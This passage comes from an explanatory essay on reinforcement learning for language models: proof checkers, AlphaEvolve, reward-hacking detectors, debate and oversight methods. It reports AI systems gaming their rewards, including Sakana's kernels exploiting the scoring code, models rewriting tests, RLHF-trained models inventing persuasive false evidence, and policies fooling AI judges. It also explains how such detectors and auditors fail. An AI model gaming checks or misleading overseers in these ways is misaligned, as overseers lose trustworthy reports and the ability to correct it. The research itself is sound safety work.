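Sometimes the solution a model fails to find only combines steps it already knows. Qu trained small models on synthetic tasks that required several operations in sequence. Some models could carry out every operation but still failed to improve, because they never sampled a complete solution during training. With a modest number of examples of combined operations, models succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to improve them substantially. Qu also cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which models that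 had learned two functions separately then learned to compose them through reinforcement learning, without demonstrations of the composition.

Outside examples can also widen coverage without reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics dataset by imitation and by DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Imitation maintained or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. On one test, DAPO scored 40.8% on single attempts and imitation scored 36.0%, but within 256 attempts imitation reached 66.9% and DAPO 55.2%. Zhai and colleagues found the opposite for imitation, so the quality and range of the demonstrations probably matter more than whether the method is imitation or reinforcement learning.

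### Why models stay close without a penalty

Coverage can shrink even without a KL penalty, which suggests that the penalty is not the main thing keeping models within their original range. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a model without the penalty and tested it on six standard sets of mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. Coverage fell on four sets and rose slightly on two. The largest fall was on AMC23, from 87.5% to 76.7%. Adding replay brought it back up to 85.0%, and so did a different training method that gives rare successes more weight.

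They trace the loss to training on answers sampled from the model itself. Suppose two correct solutions earn the same reward, but one happens to appear more often early on. Training reinforces it more often, which makes it more common still. The other solution becomes rarer until it is hardly ever sampled. This can happen even when the reward has no bias toward familiar text, such as the one found in human ratings. It also explains why real training doesn't preserve the 60%, 30% and 10% proportions from the ideal calculation.

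The number of programming problems that one three-billion-parameter model solved in more than one way fell from 73 out of 128 to as few as 22. Recent commercial models show similarly narrow behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on all 1,024 attempts at a set of graph-coloring problems, but about 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. OpenAI trains its models in several ways, so we can't attribute this narrowness to verifiable rewards alone.

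*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, found that training on a model's own samples also tends to keep it near its starting point. By Lambert's account, they could predict how much a model forgot from how far it had diverged, with a fit that explained 96% of the variation. In their tests, the use of the model's own samples accounted for the whole difference from imitation.

This closeness has benefits. Lambert also cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate with directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right." Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation lowered it to 1.3%.

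However, it doesn't prevent all forgetting. Dymetman points out that at β = 0 the objective doesn't refer to the original model, so nothing in it protects earlier skills. GLM-5's developers had removed the penalty for moving away from the original model to speed up learning, and they saw skills decline as they trained for one goal after another. In a final stage, they had the model write answers and trained it to match the probabilities that its own earlier checkpoints gave those answers. Those checkpoints included what the model had learned after the penalty was removed.

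Training can strongly favor familiar solutions even when nothing in the objective favors them. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem by a laborious method in 1% of attempts and by a more general method in 0.01%. With 16 attempts at each question, the laborious method appears about once every six questions and the general one about once every 625. Training will probably make the laborious method reliable first. After that, nearly every group of attempts is entirely correct, so all the advantages are zero and the general method is not reinforced when it appears. This calculation does not depend on β, so setting β to zero would not help.

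## Machine-checked proofs and programs: discoveries and false successes

Reinforcement learning often settles on solutions a model can already find, but some models now produce work that appears nowhere in the human record. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with code that lets a computer check at least part of the argument, and such a check doesn't depend on whether anyone has argued that way before. But when a check has gaps, a search may find those gaps instead of a discovery. In 2025, for example, a system that the company Sakana AI built to speed up programs found flaws in the code that scored it.

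### OpenAI's mathematics

The manuscripts describe solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model, a total reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI says the model worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

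OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same faulty construction. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three had checkable code. This is only weak evidence that such code prevents errors, because a single mistake caused all three withdrawals and more than half of all the manuscripts had no code.

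One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point gets one of k colors, and each link has a rule by which the color at one end determines the color at the other. Some networks have a coloring that satisfies nearly all the rules, at least a share 1 − ε. In others, no coloring satisfies more than a share ε. According to the conjecture, for any ε above zero there is a k for which telling these two kinds of network apart is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

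Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the main consequence is that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is also NP-hard. One such problem is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

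The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, said that the AI proof contains a completely new construction. She also found much of it unclear, with many references to earlier work and little explanation of them. The proof therefore seems to combine a new idea with a lot of existing human mathematics. People were also making progress in the field. Three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result as rumors of the AI proof spread, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

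In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. Aaronson (2026) explains the conjecture in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It states that no circuit of additions and multiplications whose size is polynomial in n can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers. Anthropic's proof shows that the size must be at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k·log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial. The different exponents suggest that the two companies' models found different arguments.

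Outsiders can't tell from these discoveries what made them possible. OpenAI has kept its October model closed, so they can't check whether OpenAI trained it with a KL penalty or used a proof checker to supply its reward. They also can't test how often an earlier version would have found the same proofs with enough attempts.

OpenAI has said a little about training a model for research mathematics. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the researcher James R. Lee describes a model that was then being trained to reason rigorously for many hours. It solved two test problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training went on. It's unclear whether this model produced the October manuscripts. Either way, OpenAI doesn't say in that account whether it had loosened any anchor.

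### What a proof checker guarantees

The checkable code is in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Taylor (*Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026) uses it mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of verified mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof, and people can also export the proof and check it with independent software (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). This checking helps with what *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls a trust bottleneck, since no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on.

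If Lean's kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms in every case it covers. A win rate in Go is weaker evidence, because it depends on which opponents the program has played. The kernel applies the same rules to bizarre arguments as to familiar ones. Once people have chosen the right statement, an exploit requires a fault in the checking software. A penalty on unfamiliar proofs would then prevent very few exploits, though it might still help keep training stable.

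It is harder to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The code lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it.

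A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added the assumption that n is less than 3, no number could meet both conditions, and the theorem would be true simply because it covers no cases. A proof would take a line or two, and the kernel would correctly accept it. A model rewarded only for accepted proofs would have an incentive to find such statements if it could choose what to prove.

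Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal statement in Lean and then develops a proof. A separate checker verifies every step of the proof, but it can't detect a translation that changed the problem. People can prevent this error by writing or reviewing the formal statement first.

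How much someone must read to know what a theorem claims depends on the statement, not on the proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Nobody needs to read all those lines to know what the theorem claims. But some statements are themselves long. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain.

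The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that the system proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, as in the Fermat example, but weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

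Lean code may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary of the paper's results. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more.

A similar gap exists in OpenAI's December work on four-dimensional spheres. A space can have the same topology as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on it. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which disproves a long-standing conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers go further and claim there are infinitely many.

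Someone must also run the check, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Independent checkers are also worth using, because Lean's kernel had a soundness bug in 2026, and such bugs can let a checker accept a false proof.

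In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman writes that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority. He believes such theorems but does not count them as knowledge until he has studied the proofs. This limits what people learn from the results, but it doesn't make acceptance by Lean's kernel a worse reward for training.

### AlphaEvolve's exact scores

An evaluator can also score a program's output exactly without a formal proof. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, starts with a program and an evaluator written by people. Gemini models suggest changes, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system stores promising versions for the models to build on. The models' weights stay fixed during the search, so improvements accumulate in the stored programs.

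A search that keeps each improvement it finds can partly overcome the sampling limit. Suppose an improvement requires five changes, and the model produces each one once in 100 attempts. It would produce all five together about once in 10 billion attempts. If each change raises the score by itself, the search can keep them one at a time, in any order, and needs about 230 attempts on average. This advantage disappears if the score rises only once all five changes are in place.

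AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. Anyone can verify the new method exactly by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication. The reduction grows when the method is applied repeatedly to larger tables. Ten levels of it multiply tables with about a million rows and columns, using (48/49)¹⁰, or about 81%, as many multiplications as Strassen's method.

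Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. No demonstrations of these improvements existed, but the search did not require any because the evaluators could detect an improvement when the search produced one.

An evaluator can still contain an unintended shortcut. The mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues later used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. One asked for points with certain distances exactly equal, but its evaluator allowed for tiny rounding errors. AlphaEvolve placed many points almost on top of one another so that their distances looked equal. The researchers recommend exact arithmetic, or a score that assumes the worst about any rounding error. Either fix removes the exploit without penalizing unusual arrangements of points.

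### Speed-ups that came from the scoring code

Sakana AI used a similar search in its AI CUDA Engineer, which it announced in February 2025. The system wrote CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips (unrelated to Lean's kernel). Language models proposed versions, and the system kept those that passed a correctness test and ran fastest. Sakana reported that its kernels were often 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code.

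Sakana had published the kernels, so other people could run them. One user found that a kernel with a very large reported speed-up was about three times slower than the standard code. Others read the evaluation code and found the fault. Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, pointed out that Sakana's two timing runs had given very different results, which should have been a warning.

Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid a real correctness check. The system had also found weaknesses in some of the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized and said it had strengthened its tests.

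The reward came from running programs, as AlphaEvolve's did, rather than from human preferences. But it measured speed and correctness only under the conditions that the evaluation code created. Sakana's system did not have to be given information about the flaw in advance, because selection for high scores was enough to keep any kernel that benefited from it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later removed tasks from KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana had used, when the outputs varied too little for a comparison to reveal a wrong calculation. Sakana's replacement, robust-kbench, filters out tasks with similar flaws and runs each kernel under more varied conditions, so a kernel that works only under one test setup is more likely to fail.

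Hardware limits offer another way to check reported running times. If a calculation must read one gigabyte from memory and the chip can read two terabytes per second, it needs at least half a millisecond, so a reported time of 0.05 milliseconds must be wrong. A kernel that does the whole calculation and is timed correctly will pass this test however strange its method, provided the estimate of the minimum data it must read is correct.

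### Comparing the reward with a hidden measure

Outsiders caught Sakana's mistake after the search had finished. Developers would rather detect an exploit during training, before it spreads through the model's behavior. But a detector can also penalize a legitimate solution because it is unfamiliar, so its false-positive rate matters as much as the number of exploits it catches.

The simplest test compares the reward with a measure that training does not use. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a two-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts but rewarded only the format of its answers. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting level, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Rewards that depended on the answer itself produced more than four times as much accuracy per unit of reward.

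They also measure the newly rewarded failure rate. Among outputs that earn more reward than the original model's outputs for the same inputs, this is the share that a separate judge classifies as exploits. If it is higher than the exploit rate for all outputs, the gains in reward are concentrated among exploits. In a task where the model decided whether to answer or refuse requests about images, under a reward that checked only the form of the response, the judge classified 42.6% of all outputs as exploits, and the newly rewarded failure rate was higher.

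In the chart task, this comparison doesn't penalize a solution for being new, because any method that gives the right answer counts as a success. In the safety task, a much larger model provided the hidden measure by judging the responses, and it might wrongly classify an unusual but good response as an exploit. Yao and colleagues warn that the judge may have its own biases, but they do not measure how often it rejects honest new solutions. They kept the judge out of training in the safety task. Using it as a reward would have made it another proxy for the model to exploit.

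A hidden score can also be high for the wrong reason. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden reward for safe behavior. In a world where a dangerous path is shorter, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. In another, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned nearly the maximum hidden reward for not resisting interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square that shuts the agent down for an object to collect.

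Çağatan and Zhao found that further reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two rewards. The models could already earn the visible reward, and they settled on that strategy before finding the safe one. A hidden measure can detect this problem but can't make the model sample the missing behavior.

### Discounting apparent shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, use a model's internal activity to look for exploits. They trained two small models on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests. Both models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then tried to solve the problems honestly. From about the 25th training step, they went back to rewriting the tests and succeeded.

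The exploit took over because genuine solutions were rare. When Wu and Tang gave one model, Phi-4-mini, easier problems, it kept solving them without the exploit. When they limited how many correct solutions could count in each step, exploitation began sooner. The sampling limit can therefore delay a good solution and also lead training to reinforce an exploit instead, if the exploit is easier to sample.

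To detect shortcuts, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. In each pair, one sentence expresses an intention to take an illegitimate shortcut and the other an intention to do the task properly. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two sentences over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. Each attempt at a programming problem gets a score, z, for how far the model's activity points in this direction compared with other attempts at the same problem. In a test, an exploit scored higher than a non-exploit 97% of the time.

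Their best method changes the reward, r, of any attempt with an above-average score to

r × (1 − α·s(z)), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Attempts with below-average scores keep their full reward. Wu and Tang set α to 2, so when z = 1, the reward for a solution that passes all the tests falls from 3.5 to about −1.6.

| Model and training | Exploit rate | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, no discount | 99.9% | 1.2% |
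| Phi-4-mini, with discount | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no discount | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, with discount | 15.1% | 5.1% |

When the models were not allowed to rewrite the tests during training, the discount barely changed how many problems they solved honestly. Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% without the discount and 15.0% with it, and Llama solved 6.8% either way.

Wu and Tang did not measure how often the discount falls on honest new solutions, but the formula suggests this could be a problem. Since s(z) is above one-half whenever z is positive, setting α to 2 reduces the reward for any attempt with an above-average score to zero or below. Some attempts will score above average even in a group with no exploits. When many attempts are correct, others still earn the full reward, which may be why accuracy held up.

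A rare discovery has no such backup. Suppose one of 16 attempts finds a new solution and the other 15 only compile, which earns 0.5. If the discovery has an above-average shortcut score, its reward falls from 3.5 to zero or less, which is lower than the reward for a failed attempt with a low shortcut score. This would happen about half the time if the score were unrelated to whether an honest solution was new. It could happen more often if the model represents clever, economical solutions similarly to shortcuts.

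### Keeping updates in trusted directions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main direction in which a model's weights changed stayed fairly stable in a clean training run but shifted much more in a run with an exploit. They therefore train the model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. For example, if they recorded one direction and an update moves three units along it and four units at right angles to it, they keep the three units and discard the four.

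The test used mathematics problems with a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving them. The table shows the true reward, measured with the loophole removed, for a three-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
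| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All of these runs, and Wu and Tang's, used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, the same as in DeepSeek-R1's first stage. The penalty didn't prevent the exploit in either experiment. Restricting the direction of the updates worked much better on this task and didn't lower the highest true reward.

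The method still ties the model to clean examples, but it constrains the weights instead of the outputs. Under it, the model can't learn a new skill that requires a change outside the trusted directions, however high the reward. Deng and colleagues warn that using too few directions may restrict learning too much, and they suggest updating the directions during training. They compare clean runs with exploiting runs but don't report testing how often the restriction blocks an honest new solution, which might also require a sharp change of direction.

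### Training an auditor against an exploiter

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other. The Hacker searches for answers that score highly on a fixed reward model without looking suspicious. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability, A, that an answer is genuine. The Auditor's training continues whenever the Hacker begins to fool it.

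The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a chat model on the original reward multiplied by A^γ, where γ controls how severe the discount is. In their tests, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer given 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one given 0.21 keeps about 4%.

They compared this with other methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. In the coding task, the exploits included writing the expected outputs directly into a program instead of solving the problem.

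| Training | Coding exploits | Coding problems solved | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.8% | 31.6% | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| With the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% | 78.6 |

The KL penalty reduced both exploitation and real improvement. In coding, it prevented about 25% of the rise in exploits but also about 42% of the rise in problems solved. The trade-off was better for sycophancy, where the penalty prevented about 41% of the rise in sycophancy and about 26% of the gain in helpfulness. The Auditor prevented much more exploitation and kept almost all the improvement, so the improvement lost under the KL penalty was avoidable in these tasks.

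Of these groups, only Beigi and colleagues report a false-positive rate. The Auditor wrongly flagged 6.8% of genuine answers in the sycophancy task, 4.4% in a task about excessive length and 5.6% in coding. Genuine answers kept about 80% of their reward on average. However, these answers came from the preferred responses in the original dataset, as did the Auditor's examples of good behavior. The rates therefore don't directly measure how often the Auditor would reject good answers of a kind it hadn't seen.

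The way the Auditor gets its examples of exploits could make it worse on new solutions. For each prompt, the researchers have a preferred answer and a rejected one. They give each of the Hacker's answers a suspicion score:

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the answer's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, relative to the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C compares two directions inside the reward model, the one from the rejected answer to this answer and the one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer. It is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated.

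Suppose the rejected answer has a reward of 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so G = 2. If C = 0.9, the suspicion score is 0.2. If C = 0.1, it is 1.8, and the answer is likely to become a training example of an exploit. An honest answer that is much better than the preferred one, and better in a different way, gets the same score.

The researchers also tried labeling exploits by checking task performance directly, which would avoid this mistake. The resulting Auditor was about as accurate as the original, but the tests were unlikely to reveal any advantage. Among the high-reward coding answers they examined, 303 were exploits and two were genuine. An Auditor could have rejected every genuine new solution in that group with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

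## Overseeing behavior that no person can demonstrate or easily check

A proof checker can accept an argument that no mathematician has followed. No comparable tool exists for a long report, a business plan or a research idea, so developers have to reward such work according to the judgment of an overseer, who may be a person or a model. If a model's work goes beyond what the overseer could produce, the overseer may reject a real improvement because its value isn't apparent, or approve a mistake because it is persuasive.

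An overseer who can't follow the work has to judge it by signs that usually accompany good work, such as familiar methods, fluent writing and plausible evidence. The overseer may then reject a good new method because it lacks these signs, or accept poor work because the model has learned to produce them.

Suppose one unfamiliar plan in 100 is a real improvement, and the overseer approves 60% of the improvements and 30% of the rest. Out of 10,000 such plans, the overseer approves 60 improvements and 2,970 others, so only about 2% of the approved plans are improvements. Weakening a KL penalty would let the model propose more unfamiliar plans, but only a better overseer would raise the share of approved plans that are improvements.

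### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training makes a model's answers harder for people to judge. One seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another model of the same size wrote programs. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because readers without a time limit had determined the answers to the reading questions and an average of 34 tests checked each program.

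The training rewards used weaker evidence. For reading, one reward model imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. This resembled a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The table compares their judgments of the models before and after training.

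| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first, readers were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing at random. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so the students relied on their tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they had not become careless.

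Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the main problem was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The time limits probably mattered too, but people who rate answers for training data also work quickly.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found similar effects. Preference training raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured, including unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression.

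AI judges have the same weakness. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small models on school mathematics, with no KL penalty and an AI judge that was given each solution but not the correct answer. With a three-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's solutions that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. With a one-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached almost 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. A seven-billion-parameter judge was harder to fool, but accuracy stayed at 33%. It accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

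In a control run, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, an improvement that none of the judges had produced. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even then, so the judges can't be the only reason it didn't improve.

Researchers have measured false approval more often than the rejection of good but unfamiliar work. *SLMJury* (2026) gives some evidence on both. In 60–65% of their errors, its three best judges accepted a wrong answer. But on competition mathematics, the judges sometimes rejected correct solutions because of uncommon notation or a nonstandard derivation.

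### Debate with human judges

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a judge to supervise more capable models. One model defends an answer and another argues against it. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge picks a winner, and training can use the verdict as a reward. The judge can assess specific objections without redoing the work. For example, someone who could not have written a 40-page market report may still be able to check the opposing model's claim that a table on page 12 counts the same sales twice.

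Debate could also protect an improvement from hasty rejection. If one debater calls the parcel company's trolley round a waste of time, the other can point out that drivers spend an hour looking for parking.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct. Consultancy resembles ordinary preference training, where the overseer hears only the model's case. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

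In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing arguments from AI models. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% overall, with similar gains for those who began with mainstream views and those who began with skeptical ones. A single AI adviser lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9%.

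*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technological subjects that few people know, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject, so their accuracy before the debate was only 41.3%. It rose to 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

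Debate thus corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the judges still got more than 40% of the questions wrong. Judges who answered a related question instead improved from 50.6% to 58.4% accuracy, which could also be due to chance. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several people rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different kinds of judges. A panel meant to recognize new ideas should therefore probably include different kinds of judges, and voting may work better than seeking agreement.

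Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop was not statistically significant.

### When a critique helps an AI judge

Some early successes of debate came from experiments in which the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. These experiments test whether debate can bring out hidden evidence, but an overseer of a new plan often has all the evidence and can't tell what it means.

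*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this harder case with programming problems and visual puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and another copy of that model could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model, which saw the whole problem, then judged the answer. The score in the table gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving every answer.

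| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score compared with no critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critique. Neither condition held in the last two rows, where the critic was about as accurate as the judge alone and the judge checked much less once it had a critique to summarize. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

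Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. The critique mainly reduced false approvals, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings, and left the rate of mistaken rejections about the same. Elasky and colleagues consider false approvals worse for training because a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. But if that answer is a rare improvement, the model may not produce it again, so training may never reward it.

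### Training with a critic

A judge that does well on a fixed set of arguments may fail once training rewards models for persuading it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training.

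For each problem, the model wrote a solution and then, as the critic, a critique of it. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards did not depend on the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, so it helped train a model well beyond its own level, though these problems had definite answers.

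This success depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The judge was biased toward long arguments, so it must have been rejecting most correct solutions. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues warn that it also stops the critic from making more detailed points. When the solver can reply, the limit applies to its reply too, and an unfamiliar method may need a longer defense than a familiar one.

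Reviewing scientific papers is closer to the tasks that have no exact checker. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals. According to the summary of the results in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticism, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review.

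However, GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct. AI reviews also resembled one another much more than human reviews did, so adding more AI critics may produce few new objections. In a 2025 test on 91 errors that authors had confirmed in their own papers, no model found more than 21.1% of them, and no more than 6.1% of the errors any model reported were among the 91. An overseer who believed every reported error would have rejected a lot of sound work, though models have improved since then.

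### Rewarding a step by its predicted worth

A plan with several steps creates another problem, because an early step can change how the overseer scores the later ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a training method to address this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action a in situation s is

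r(s, a) + expected total of all later rewards

MONA replaces the second part with a forecast:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Later rewards are used to train later actions, but never the earlier action that made those rewards possible.

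Suppose a van holds 200 parcels and a driver usually delivers 100 of them in a day. A program plans the day's work by choosing first how to prepare, then how to deliver. Preparation earns no immediate reward, and the delivery step earns one point for each parcel scanned as delivered.

| First step | Overseer's forecast | Parcels later scanned | Parcels really delivered |
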